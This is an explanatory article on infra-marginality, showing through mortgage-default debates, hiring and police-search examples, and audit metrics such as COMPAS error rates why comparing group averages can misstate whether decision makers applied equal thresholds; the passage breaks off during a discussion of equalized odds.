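# Infra-marginality in discrimination measurement: why group averages can mislead

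## What an auditor can and cannot see

Infra-marginality is a problem in the statistical measurement of discrimination. It arises when an investigator compares outcomes for the selected members of two groups, such as how many hires do the job well or how many borrowers repay, to infer whether both groups faced the same standard. A stricter standard changes the decision only for people close to it, but an average includes everyone who met the standard. If one group has more people who met it easily, the averages can differ even when the standard is the same. Economists and lawyers worked out the problem in the context of mortgages and police searches, but it can affect any decision in which someone selects from a pool of candidates and later learns how the selected ones did.

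### One hiring decision

Suppose an employer is choosing among applicants for one kind of job. An applicant's *qualification* is the probability that they would do the job well if hired, given everything the employer can know at the time from the CV, interview and references. The employer hires everyone whose qualification reaches a minimum, the *threshold*, of say 50 percent. An applicant at 50 percent is a *marginal candidate*, whom the employer would have rejected if a reference had been slightly worse. Economists call an applicant at 90 percent *infra-marginal*, because the employer could raise the threshold a good deal and still hire that person.

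A year later an auditor arrives. The records show each applicant's group, the decision and, for those hired, how the work went. They do not show applicants' qualifications, the threshold, or how the rejected applicants would have done. The auditor must use these records to determine whether the employer applied a *double standard*, meaning different thresholds for different groups. Gaebler and Goel (2025) define discrimination this way in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, and most tests in the field use the same definition. It does not require bad intent. A bank that habitually underestimates one group's chances of repaying, then applies a single cut-off to those estimates, in effect holds that group to a higher standard.

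Economists distinguish two reasons for treating groups differently. *Taste-based discrimination* is holding a group to a different threshold out of preference. An employer who would rather not have members of a group around hires one only when the expected performance makes up for it. *Statistical discrimination* is using group membership to predict performance. An employer who has seen past hires from one group do worse may lower the estimate for every new applicant from that group and then apply the usual threshold. Two applicants with identical files can then get different answers, even though the threshold is the same for both. US law forbids this in mortgage lending, as Yinger points out in *Why Default Rates Cannot Shed Light on Mortgage Discrimination* (1996). In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) test only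 for taste-based discrimination and describe this as standard in empirical work on racial bias. An auditor who finds that an employer applies the same threshold to every group has therefore not ruled out statistical discrimination.

### Two simple tests

An auditor can start with a *benchmark test*, which compares the groups' *selection rates*, the share of each group's applicants whom the employer hired. If the employer hired 40 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women, the cause may be bias, or the men who applied may have been better qualified. Researchers call this the qualified-pool problem, and they usually adjust for it by comparing men and women with the same degree, experience and test score. But the auditor can adjust only for what is in the records, and the employer, who met the applicants, may have noticed something the records omit. If that information bears on performance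 and differs on average between the groups, the auditor will mistake its effect for an effect of group membership, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

A well-known benchmark test in lending illustrates how much adjustment can matter. In 1992 Alicia Munnell and three colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked 131 lenders for 38 further items of information on their mortgage applicants. Lenders in the area had turned down about 30 percent of black and Hispanic applicants and 11 percent of white ones. Browne and Tootell, who worked on the study, restated its main result in a 1995 defence: minority applicants with the same finances, credit histories, jobs and neighbourhoods as the white applicants would have faced a denial rate of 17 percent, compared with 11 percent for white applicants. Adjustment therefore removed roughly two-thirds of the gap. The remaining six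 points are discrimination, or else something the lenders knew and the researchers did not. The second explanation is less plausible because the Boston team had asked underwriters and bank examiners what mattered and tried to collect all of it, but it remains possible.

The economist Gary Becker proposed a way around the missing information. It starts from the premise of *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) that prejudice costs money. A prejudiced lender passes up profitable loans to minority applicants and approves only those good enough to overcome the lender's distaste. In a 1993 *Business Week* column quoted by Yinger, Becker argued that if banks discriminate, the default rate on the loans they approve for black and Hispanic borrowers "should be lower, not higher" than on loans to whites. The *outcome test* applies this reasoning in reverse. When approved minority borrowers repay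 more often than approved white borrowers, they may well have faced a higher threshold. When the women an employer hires outperform the men, perhaps the employer asked more of the women. The test compares groups by their *success rate*, the share of a group's selected candidates who turn out well.

An auditor can use the outcome test without knowing what the lender knew. Whatever the loan officer saw has already gone into the decision, so the auditor only has to count repayments. But the success rate averages over everyone above the threshold, so it depends on how qualification is distributed within the group as well as on where the threshold lies. A group can have a higher success rate than another while facing the same threshold, or even a lower one.

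In symbols, write Q for qualification and t for the threshold a group faces. Then

selection rate = P(Q ≥ t)

success rate = E[Q | Q ≥ t]

where the second expression is the average of Q among those who reach t. Neither quantity is t itself. The success rate cannot fall below t, so it does put a ceiling on the threshold, but the threshold may lie anywhere beneath that ceiling.

Several researchers noticed this problem early. Richard Peterson applied Becker's premise to lending in a 1981 study of sex discrimination in bank loans, and warned that average loan performance can mislead when the groups differ in their spread of expected returns. George Galster, and separately James Carr and Isaac Megbolugbe, made the point about mortgages in 1993. James Heckman's *Detecting Discrimination* (1998) raised a closely related problem with studies that send matched pairs of applicants to employers. Groups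 with the same average but a different spread pass a single threshold at different rates. Simoiu and colleagues credit Ian Ayres, writing on police searches in 2002, with the first detailed discussion. That seems slightly unfair to the mortgage economists, who by then had diagrammed the problem, worked through the arithmetic and debated the consequences for most of a decade.

### The mortgage-default dispute

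The dispute began with the Boston study. In January 1993, Peter Brimelow and Leslie Spencer wrote in *Forbes* that a table in the study undermined its conclusion. Foreclosure rates were similar in Boston's minority and white neighbourhoods, and they argued that foreclosures should have been rarer in the minority neighbourhoods if lenders had been holding minority borrowers to a higher standard. Becker's column in April gave the argument more credibility.

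The table was poorly suited to the purpose because, as Browne and Tootell observe, it recorded the neighbourhood and not the owner's race, and more than half of the minority applicants in the study were planning to buy in mostly white areas. But the reasoning would have failed even if the table had recorded race. Replying in the Boston Fed's review in 1993, Tootell asked readers to imagine minority borrowers bunched just above the approval threshold and white borrowers spread evenly over the range above it. Minority borrowers would then default more often, even though everyone faced the same threshold. Tootell ranked the Boston applicants by their estimated risk of default, and the minority applications did cluster towards the risky end.

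James Berkovec, Glenn Canner, Stuart Gabriel and Timothy Hannan, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, Freddie Mac and the University of Southern California, then made a more serious version of the argument. They used records of home loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government programme that serves relatively risky borrowers. Their first study, *Race, Redlining, and Residential Mortgage Loan Performance*, appeared in 1994. The best-known exchange concerns a later study by Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1996). *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance* followed nearly 220,000 loans made between 1987 and 1989 and counted the defaults up to early 1993. Of the 1987 loans, 9.0 percent of those to black borrowers had ended in default, compared with 4.3 percent of those to white borrowers.

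They did not rest anything on that raw comparison. They cited Peterson, and said outright that simple averages mislead when one group has more highly qualified members. Their test was subtler. Suppose a lender judges each applicant by a creditworthiness index

C = Xβ + ε

where Xβ sums up what researchers can find in the data (income, size of loan, neighbourhood and so on) and ε is whatever else the lender noticed. Now compare a black and a white borrower with the same X, twins on paper. If the lender demands a higher C of black applicants, then the black twin needed a better ε to get the loan. Approved black borrowers should therefore default less often than their white twins.

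With the controls in place, black borrowers from 1987 had a default rate about two percentage points above that of comparable white borrowers, so the controls accounted for about half of the raw gap. The later years followed the same pattern. Berkovec and colleagues concluded that their findings "argue against allegations of substantial levels of bias in mortgage lending". In January 1995, the *American Banker* and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the work as a challenge to claims of loan bias. Mortgage lenders cited it in their defence, according to *Flaws in the Use of Loan Defaults To Test for Mortgage Lending Discrimination* (Ross, 1996). The Department of Housing and Urban Development then published an exchange on the subject in its journal *Cityscape*.

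Quigley (1996) argued in *Mortgage Performance and Housing Market Discrimination* that higher default rates among black borrowers are consistent with equal standards, a higher standard for black applicants or a higher standard for white applicants, so they are no evidence of whether lenders discriminate. Browne and Tootell had already illustrated the second possibility with numbers. In their example, lenders refuse minority applicants above a 4 percent risk of default and white applicants above 5 percent, yet minority borrowers still default more often, at 2.4 percent against 2.3. Quigley attributed the mistake of treating default rates as evidence to a confusion of marginal with average borrowers, and partly blamed the vocabulary. In applied economics, a "marginal" effect usually means the effect of one variable with the others held constant, which has nothing to do with people at the threshold.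 *Mortgage Default Rates and Borrower Race*, a later study of conventional mortgages, found that black households had "higher marginal default rates", apparently in this sense, and interpreted this as no evidence of discrimination.

Quigley's diagram deals with whole populations, whereas Berkovec and colleagues compared borrowers with identical paperwork. Their comparison supports the inference only if ε, the part of the index that the researchers cannot see, has the same distribution in both groups. Applicants with identical paperwork still differ in ε, and if black applicants tend to have worse values, a single cut-off leaves approved black borrowers with a worse average. Ross drew this case. Matching on paperwork therefore moves the infra-marginality problem from the whole index to ε.

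Adding more controls creates a different problem, which Galster (1996) described as a dilemma in *Comparing Loan Performance Between Races as a Test for Discrimination*. If the researchers recorded everything the lender saw, there would be no ε left, and twins would default at the same rate whether or not the lender discriminated, provided race itself did not predict default. The test therefore works only if some information is missing. But if a lot is missing, nobody can tell whether a difference in default comes from the lender's standard or from the missing facts. Berkovec and colleagues replied in *Response to Critiques of “Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance”* (1996) that with complete information one could simply compare the weakest approved borrower in each group, which is true but is a different test from the one they had run.

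Yinger raised the problem of facts that even the lender cannot see, such as whether a borrower has relatives who would help with the payments. A study of defaults has to account for these facts because they influence who defaults, but a study of loan denials can ignore them because a lender cannot act on what it does not know. Yinger added that the "defaults" in such data are really foreclosures, and that a lender who gives white borrowers more time to catch up will produce a racial gap after the loan is made. Berkovec and colleagues had some evidence against this last point, since quick foreclosure should keep losses down, but losses on black borrowers' defaults were, if anything, higher. Ross objected that they had controlled only for what the lender knew when approving the loan, not for what had happened to the borrower since.

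In their response, Berkovec and colleagues softened their main conclusion but defended their method. They wrote that their results "do not prove that discrimination does not exist". That inference would require assuming that the facts lenders saw and researchers did not are unrelated to race, and that race does not predict default after controlling for everything the lender saw. They also fairly pointed out that if minority applicants look worse on the missing facts, as they tend to on the recorded ones, default studies are biased against finding discrimination and denial studies are biased towards finding it. Ross, Galster and Yinger (1996), in *Rejoinder to Berkovec, Canner, Gabriel, and Hannan*, accepted this for facts the lender knew. From the default figures they concluded only that any discrimination had not been large enough to outweigh underlying differences in the tendency to default,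 which was nearly what the response had said. Brueckner (1996), reviewing the exchange as an outsider in *Default Rates and Mortgage Discrimination*, thought the critics were correct but that Berkovec and colleagues had hardly overstated their case, since their original paper had admitted most of the objections.

The outcome test lost much of its original appeal once researchers added controls to deal with infra-marginality. Becker's version let the auditor do without the lender's information, but the controls required it, and the most important piece, the borrower's credit history, was missing from the FHA data. Berkovec and colleagues estimated that its absence inflated the race effect by as much as 40 percent, too little to change the result. Cotterman (2002), in *New Evidence on the Relationship Between Race and Mortgage Default*, checked this using FHA loans that had credit scores, with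 60,000 to 75,000 loans from applications made in each of 1992, 1994 and 1996. Without the scores, black borrowers were significantly more likely to default in all three years. With them, the estimated effect of being black fell to less than a quarter of its size for 1992 and less than a third for 1994, and became negative for 1996. By the logic of the original test, only the 1996 loans would count as evidence of discrimination against black applicants. Cotterman declined to take the results as support for either side.

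## How one hiring threshold produces unequal averages

Sixteen hires are enough to reproduce the error behind the mortgage dispute, which drew on hundreds of thousands of loans. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) constructed such an example in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, while designing a test for LinkedIn's recommendation algorithms. An employer receives equally many applications from two groups, O and X. The employer can see each applicant's qualification and hires everyone at 0.6 or above, regardless of group, so there is no double standard.

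### Sixteen hires

Four members of group O reach the threshold, two of them at 0.6, one at 0.8 and one at 1.0. Each hire succeeds with a probability equal to their qualification, so the success rate to expect from the group is

(2 × 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.75

Twelve members of group X reach it, four at 0.6, five at 0.8 and three at 1.0, which gives

(4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 + 3 × 1.0) / 12 = 0.78

The employer applied the same threshold, 0.6, to both groups. X's hires do better on average because a third of them are right at the threshold, compared with half of O's. An auditor who runs the outcome test on these figures wrongly infers that the employer set a higher threshold for group X.

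Yu and Saint-Jacques then change the mix of X's twelve hires to three at 0.6, four at 0.8 and five at 1.0. Their average rises to 0.83, and the gap between the groups grows from three points to eight, although the employer's rule hasn't changed. An auditor who followed this employer from one year to the next might well report that it was treating group X increasingly badly.

With so few hires, nobody could tell a three-point gap from chance. If every number were a thousand times larger, the gap would still be three points, but it would be more than four standard errors from zero. The auditor would then correctly reject the hypothesis of equal success rates with great confidence, but would be just as wrong about the thresholds as before.

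But the lowest qualification among the hires is 0.6 in both groups and under both versions of X. People hired at 0.6 succeed 60 percent of the time. Yu and Saint-Jacques call the expected outcome of a group's least qualified hires its *marginal outcome*, and show that it changes with the hiring rule. If the employer hires members of O at 0.4 or above but members of X only at 0.8 or above, the marginal outcomes are 0.4 and 0.8, equal to the thresholds. An auditor, however, cannot tell from the personnel records which hires only just met the threshold.

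### Equal averages under a double standard

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and miss a real difference in thresholds because everyone faces the same cut-off. In another example from Yu and Saint-Jacques, applicants are hired if they score at least 0.6. The score equals true qualification in group O but is 0.2 too low for everyone in group X. An applicant from O with a qualification of 0.6 is hired, while an equally qualified applicant from X scores 0.4 and is rejected. Members of X need a true qualification of 0.8 to be hired.

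The employer hires six people from each group: one at 0.6, one at 0.8 and four at 1.0 from O, and three at 0.8 and three at 1.0 from X. Both groups average 0.9, and since equal numbers applied, the selection rates match too. An auditor who ran both simple tests would find nothing wrong.

Suppose three members of X had a qualification of 0.6 and were rejected because of the error. With a correct score, the employer would have hired them, and X's average would have been 0.8, ten points below O's. The faulty score excluded the weakest of the people who deserved a job, which raised X's average by just enough to close the gap. A company that treated equal success rates as a sign of fairness would have judged the biased score fairer than the accurate one.

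### Searching drivers

In police searches, the candidates are drivers whom officers have stopped, qualification is the probability that a driver is carrying contraband, and the threshold is the lowest probability at which an officer searches. Nobody wants to be searched, so the group with the *lower* threshold faces discrimination. An auditor therefore suspects discrimination against a group when searches of its members find contraband less often than searches of other drivers.

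Simoiu and colleagues imagine two types of white drivers that officers can easily tell apart, one with a 1 percent chance of carrying contraband and the other with a 75 percent chance. Black drivers have either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. Officers search anyone with at least a 10 percent chance, regardless of race, so they find contraband in 75 percent of searches of white drivers and 50 percent of searches of black drivers. The outcome test would wrongly indicate that officers search black drivers on weaker evidence. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, give the same example with pedestrians and weapons.

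The proportions of the two types affect how often officers search, but not how often the searches succeed. Whether one white driver in ten is high-risk or one in a thousand, officers search only high-risk drivers, and 75 percent of them have contraband.

The example also shows that marginal outcomes reveal a threshold only when some candidates are close to it. No driver has a probability near 10 percent, so officers with a threshold of 2 percent or 45 percent would search the same people. They could even apply a double standard, with a threshold of 5 percent for black drivers and 40 percent for white drivers, without changing a single decision. If the marginal outcome is the outcome of the least suspicious drivers searched, it is 75 percent for white drivers and 50 percent for black drivers, which is no more informative than the averages. It is reasonable to expect candidates near the threshold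 when the applicant pool is large and the judgement finely graded, but much less so at a small firm that hires four people a year.

### The threshold plus the excess

All these cases follow from one identity. With Q for qualification and t for the threshold, as before,

E[Q | Q ≥ t] = t + E[Q − t | Q ≥ t]

The left side is the success rate. The last term is the *mean excess*, the average amount by which the people selected clear the threshold. For the hiring examples the figures are:

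| Hires | Threshold | Mean excess | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example, group O | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| First example, group X | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| First example, group X after the change | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Faulty score, group O | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Faulty score, group X | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The gap between two groups' averages is therefore the gap between their thresholds plus the gap between their mean excesses. An auditor who has only the averages can't tell how much of the gap comes from each. In the first example, the thresholds are equal, so the whole gap comes from the difference in mean excess. With the faulty score, a threshold gap of 0.2 and an excess gap of 0.2 in the other direction cancel out, so the averages are equal even though the thresholds differ.

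*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes the same ambiguity in algorithms that sort people into two classes, where the success rate is called precision. Precision rises with the threshold, but also with the base rate, which is the share of the whole group who would succeed if everyone were selected. A group with lower precision may face a lower threshold or may have a lower base rate.

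People below the threshold do not appear in the identity. If a thousand more people from group O applied and all fell below the threshold, O's selection rate would fall sharply, but its success rate would stay at 0.75. This is an advantage of the outcome test over the benchmark test, because the auditor does not have to account for who was encouraged to apply or who applied with little chance of being hired. The result of the outcome test depends on how the two groups compare above the threshold.

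The problem also arises when probabilities vary smoothly instead of taking only a few values like 0.6 and 0.8. Gaebler and Goel draw two smooth, single-peaked curves for the repayment chances of two groups of loan applicants. A lender approves everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. In one group 71 percent of the approved borrowers repay, and in the other 64 percent. The mean excess is 21 points in the first group and 14 in the second, so the outcome test would wrongly suggest that the lender applied a stricter standard to the first.

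### A lower mean and a wider spread

Two groups of applicants can differ in their average quality or in how much they vary around that average. These differences affect the hires in different ways. The normal distribution makes this easy to see because it has one parameter for each, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ.

A probability cannot exceed 1, whereas a normal distribution has no upper end. So for this calculation, let qualification be what the employer expects an applicant to be worth, net of wages, in some convenient unit. A threshold of t = 0 then means hiring everyone who is worth at least their wage. The average among those hired is

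μ + σ · φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (t − μ) / σ

Here a is the distance from the group's mean up to the threshold, in standard deviations. φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point, and 1 − Φ(a) is the area under the curve to the right of that point, which is the selection rate. For a group with μ = 0 and σ = 1, the threshold is at the mean, so a = 0, the height is 0.399 and the area is 0.5. The employer therefore hires half the applicants, and those hired average 0.399 / 0.5, or 0.80.

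The next table compares this group with one with a lower mean and one with a wider spread. The last column gives the threshold that would bring each group's average to 0.80.

| Group | μ | σ | Selection rate | Average among hires | Threshold for an average of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Lower mean | −0.5 | 1 | 31% | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Wider spread | 0 | 1.5 | 50% | 1.20 | −0.68 |

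Lowering the mean by 0.5 lowers the average among hires by only 0.16. Most of the difference appears in the selection rate, because many applicants who would have pulled the average down now fall below the threshold. Widening the spread instead leaves the selection rate at 50 percent, because the threshold is at the mean and stretching a distribution around its mean moves nobody across it. But everyone above the threshold is now 50 percent further above it, so the average among hires rises by half.

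The selection rate stays the same only because the threshold equals the mean. With a threshold of 1, the employer hires 16 percent of the baseline group and 25 percent of the group with the wider spread. With a threshold of −1, it hires 84 and 75 percent. So a demanding employer hires a larger share of the more varied group, and a lenient one hires a larger share of the more uniform group, even without any preference between them. Heckman identified this effect in studies of matched applicants. But the average among hires is higher in the more varied group at every threshold. It is 1.90 compared with 1.53 at a threshold of 1, and 0.64 compared with 0.29 at −1.

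The two effects can also combine. A group with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 has weaker applicants on average than the baseline group, but its hires average 1.03. The employer hires only 37 percent of its applicants, so selection rates and success rates both wrongly suggest discrimination against the group.

The last column of the table shows what an employer would have to do to make the averages equal. Applicants from the group with the lower mean would need to reach 0.21 instead of 0, and the share hired would fall from 31 to 24 percent. The employer would expect all the applicants who lost out to be worth more than their wage. For the group with the wider spread, the employer would have to lower the threshold to −0.68 and hire people it expected to lose money on. Equal averages across these three groups would therefore be evidence that the employer was applying different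 thresholds to them.

Averages are also rather insensitive to the threshold, which is what the auditor wants to know. If the baseline group's threshold rises from 0 to 0.1, the average among its hires rises by only 0.06, from 0.80 to 0.86, because the mean excess over the threshold shrinks as the threshold rises. Widening the group's spread by just 8 percent, with the threshold still at 0, would raise the average by the same amount. An auditor would need to know a great deal about the two groups to rule out such a small difference in spread.

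### Why one group may vary more

Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the mean of a group's distribution of probabilities is the group's base rate, so it does not depend on what the decision maker knows. The spread does depend on it. Very informative evidence puts most people close to 0 or 1, while poor evidence leaves everyone near the group's average, because the decision maker has little reason to put them anywhere else.

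Suppose that half the applicants in each of two groups would do a job well. The employer knows the schools and former employers of the first group, so it can tell that half of those applicants have an 80 percent chance of succeeding and the other half have a 20 percent chance. The second group's references come from places the employer has never heard of, so it gives every applicant in that group a 50 percent chance. If it hires everyone with at least a 50 percent chance, it hires half of the first group, 80 percent of whom succeed, and all of the second group, 50 percent of whom succeed. Both groups face the same threshold and contain the same share of good workers, so the thirty-point gap comes from the employer's better information about the first group. If the threshold rose to 60 percent, the employer would hire the same applicants from the first group and none from the second.

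Simoiu and colleagues suggest how something similar could happen in traffic stops. Innocent members of a minority who expect the police to treat them badly may seem nervous or evasive, which makes them harder to tell from the guilty. An officer's estimates of the likelihood of guilt would then vary less from person to person within that group.

Some differences in spread, though, may reflect the decision maker's choices rather than the applicants. Gaebler and Goel observe that when it is much harder to tell good candidates from bad in one group, one might ask whether the decision makers are deliberately ignoring useful evidence. Lenders did roughly this when they judged applicants by neighbourhood and disregarded their individual finances. The employer in the example could have telephoned the unfamiliar referees. An auditor who finds equal thresholds has taken the employer's information as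 given, and may have good reason to ask why the employer had so little.

### What an average does establish

A group's success rate does set an upper limit on the threshold the group faced. In the first hiring example, an auditor could correctly conclude that O's threshold was no higher than 0.75 and X's no higher than 0.78, though the actual threshold was 0.6 for both. For the drivers, the limits are 75 and 50 percent, and the actual threshold was 10 percent.

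The limit is looser when more people clear the threshold easily, and with real data it can be very loose. A later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* uses survey data on about 15,000 American adults to estimate each person's risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race. The proposed rule, to screen anyone with a risk of at least 1.5 percent, would select 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans. Overall, 11 percent of Asian Americans and 9 percent of white Americans have diabetes, and nearly all of these cases are among the people screened. Dividing 11 by 0.81 and 9 by 0.69 therefore gives a success rate of roughly 13 percent in both groups. An auditor who had only these success rates could say that the threshold was at most about 13 percent, which is nearly nine times its real value. The auditor would also see almost no difference between the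 groups, although their selection rates differ by twelve points.

When the recorded outcome is a failure, such as default, a lender who accepts applicants up to some maximum risk will have a default rate below that maximum. The default rate is therefore a lower limit on the lender's cut-off. In Browne and Tootell's mortgage example, each group's default rate is below its cut-off, but the group with the higher cut-off has the lower default rate.

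To establish which of two thresholds is higher, the auditor needs an upper limit for one group and a lower limit for the other. Two upper limits are not enough. A written policy might provide the lower limit. If a firm's own rules require a 70 percent chance of success from members of group X, and its hires from group O succeed 65 percent of the time, then O must have faced a lower threshold, whatever the distributions look like. The outcomes of rejected applicants could also provide a lower limit, because their average success rate cannot exceed the threshold they failed to reach. If the rejected members of X would have succeeded more often than the hired members of O, the two groups could not have faced the same threshold. But an auditor's records seldom contain outcomes for rejected applicants.

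All of this assumes the employer keeps to the threshold. If the employer sometimes hires people below it, as a favour or by mistake, the average can fall below it too. The limit also applies to the expected success rate, so the observed rate in a small sample may be lower by chance. With four hires from group O, the standard error of the observed rate is 20 percentage points.

### When averages and margins coincide

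The average equals the threshold only when the mean excess is zero, which means that every selected candidate is exactly at the threshold. That would be unlikely in an ordinary applicant pool. Some economists have argued that it should happen in policing, because drivers who know they are likely to be searched will carry contraband less often until all the drivers whom officers search are equally likely to have it. This equilibrium argument also requires that shared probability to equal the threshold. In the example of the two types of driver, every white driver whom officers searched had the same 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, but the threshold was 10 percent.

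*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) explains a more practical way to reach the same result, through prices. A lender can charge riskier borrowers more. If competition and indifference to risk lead the lender to set interest rates so that every loan has the same expected return, then a borrower who barely qualified is as profitable in expectation as one who qualified easily. Average profits should then be the same across groups even when default rates differ, and a group with unusually high profits has probably been charged too much.

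The online lending platform that Coots and colleagues audited did not quite fit these assumptions, because it aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. Average returns could therefore differ between groups even under consistent pricing, so infra-marginality was still a problem. Coots and colleagues worked out which direction of gap it would produce. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, compared with between 8.3 and 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Black borrowers were among the riskiest groups, and the platform's target returns for them were among the highest. Consistent pricing should thus have made their loans slightly more profitable than average, so the lender's dislike of risk cannot explain why they were less profitable. An auditor who cannot eliminate infra-marginality may still be able to show that it would produce a gap in the opposite direction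 from the one observed. An employer who pays everyone in a job the same wage, however, cannot adjust pay to each worker's value, so its best hires will be worth more to it than its marginal ones.

The outcome test works if the group with the higher average also has the higher threshold, even if the averages don't equal the thresholds. The averages will be ordered the same way as the thresholds if the two groups have the same distribution of qualification at and above the lower threshold. Lowering a group's threshold can only add people weaker than those already selected, so, as Gaebler and Goel note in their proof, it can only reduce the success rate. If the distributions are identical, a difference in averages must therefore come from a difference in thresholds, although for normal distributions the difference in averages will be smaller.

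Comparing candidates with similar records does not guarantee this condition, as the mortgage dispute showed. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), an audit of decisions on submitted papers, compares outcomes for papers with the same average reviewer score. But the person making the final decision has also read the paper, the full reviews and the authors' reply, so the accepted papers at a given score can include some that were never in doubt.

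## Which common audit figures mislead

Audits of hiring tools usually report selection rates, error rates and average scores alongside the success rate, and some also check whether the same score predicts the same performance in every group. Most of these figures have the same weakness as the success rate, as an example with one hypothetical employer can show.

### Six figures for one employer

An employer uses a tool whose scores equal applicants' true qualifications. The employer receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and hires everyone who scores at least 0.6.

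| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants from A | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Applicants from B | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The next table gives the usual audit figures for both groups. Its last column shows what would happen if the employer lowered the threshold to 0.4 for group B alone.

| Figure | Question it answers | A, threshold 0.6 | B, threshold 0.6 | B, threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
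| Selection rate | What share of applicants got the job? | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Success rate (precision) | What share of hires did well? | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| False positive rate | Of those who would do badly, what share got the job? | 39% | 17% | 47% |
| False negative rate | Of those who would do well, what share missed out? | 22% | 50% | 20% |
| Average score | How highly did the tool rate the group? | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
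| Calibration at a score of 0.6 | Of those with this score, what share would do well? | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Auditors usually report selection rates as a *selection-rate ratio*, which divides a group's rate by the highest rate of any group. Here the ratio is 30 / 60, or 0.50.

Everyone faces the same threshold of 0.6, and the groups differ only in their qualification distributions, yet every figure except calibration differs between them. B's low selection rate and high false negative rate suggest that the employer was too hard on B. But B's hires do slightly worse than A's, which under the outcome test would suggest that the employer was too easy on B.

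Lowering B's threshold to 0.4 introduces a double standard, but it also makes the selection rates identical and brings the false negative rates within about two points of each other. An auditor who looked only at those two figures would prefer the employer with the double standard.

Extra applicants with no chance of being hired lower a group's selection rate and false positive rate but don't change its success rate. If 100 more members of B applied who could not do the job, and the threshold stayed at 0.6, the selection-rate ratio would fall to 0.25 and B's false positive rate would fall from 17 to 6 percent, but its false negative rate would not change.

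### Error rates in Broward County

Error rates look like a better measure of fairness than selection rates because they take account of how people turn out. But they depend on the same two things as the success rate, the threshold and the distribution:

false positive rate = P(Q ≥ t | would fail)

false negative rate = P(Q < t | would succeed)

In group A, 46 of the 100 applicants would fail if the employer hired everyone. The 30 hires at 0.6 account for 12 of these failures and the 30 at 0.8 for another 6, so the false positive rate is 18 / 46. The employer could reduce this rate by raising the threshold, but a different mix of applicants would change it too. An auditor of a real hiring tool would have trouble calculating either rate, because both require knowing how rejected applicants would have done.

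The best-known dispute over error rates concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In bail decisions, a "positive" is a person the court considers risky, so a false positive is someone flagged or detained who would not have reoffended. In 2016 ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, the tool had a higher false positive rate for black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white ones. The tool's developers replied that defendants it labelled high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups, in effect defending it with equal success rates.

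*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* rejects the figures both sides chose. The threshold and a group's risk distribution together determine all of that group's error rates. Groups that reoffend at different overall rates have different risk distributions, so a single threshold will generally produce different error rates. The main exception is a tool that predicts perfectly, because it makes no errors in either group.

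Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each Broward defendant's risk of arrest for a new violent offence. The rearrest rate was 21 percent for black defendants and 12 percent for white defendants. They then supposed that a court detains everyone with a risk of at least 25 percent, so it would detain four people at the threshold to prevent one violent crime. This rule gives black defendants a much higher false positive rate. To equalize the rates with the smallest overall loss, the court would need thresholds of 31 percent for black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (The 2018 text swaps these two numbers, but its conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a standard follows only from the order given here.) Equalizing detention rates would require almost the same thresholds, 31 and 16 percent.

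The court would then detain a white defendant with a 20 percent risk and release a black defendant with a 30 percent risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this could hurt both groups. Some white defendants would go to jail even though they qualified for release under the court's own standard. If most violence happens within communities, black residents would suffer most of the extra crime committed by the higher-risk black defendants the court released.

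The Broward data do not support the claim, made by some researchers, that a high false positive rate is a sign that a tool has poorer information about a group. A common measure of predictive power is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. It was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the black defendants' scores less accurate by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal when predictive power for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, so a county could pass this fairness check by discarding most of the predictive power of its scores for black defendants.

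These results assume that the rearrest figures are accurate. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 21 and 12 percent is an error in the data. Corbett-Davies and Goel used violent offences because they expected less of this bias there, but they could not rule it out. The false positive rate still measures how often people who would have done nothing wrong lose their liberty. A county may care about a gap in this rate whatever its cause, but the gap cannot establish that a judge used different thresholds.

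### Two attempts to break equalized odds

*Equalized odds* requires that, among candidates with the same outcome, scores have the same distribution in every group. When the tool gives only a yes or a no, this means every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Yu and Saint-Jacques offer two counterexamples to it, based on the LinkedIn feature that ranks people a member might want to connect with.

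In one case, a fair ranking fails equalized odds. Everyone's score equals their true qualification, and the member viewing the list invites everyone scoring 0.6 or above. The scores of those invited can still be distributed differently in the two groups, as they were for the sixteen hires in the earlier example. Under equalized odds, the ranking would then count as unfair because the groups' qualifications differ.

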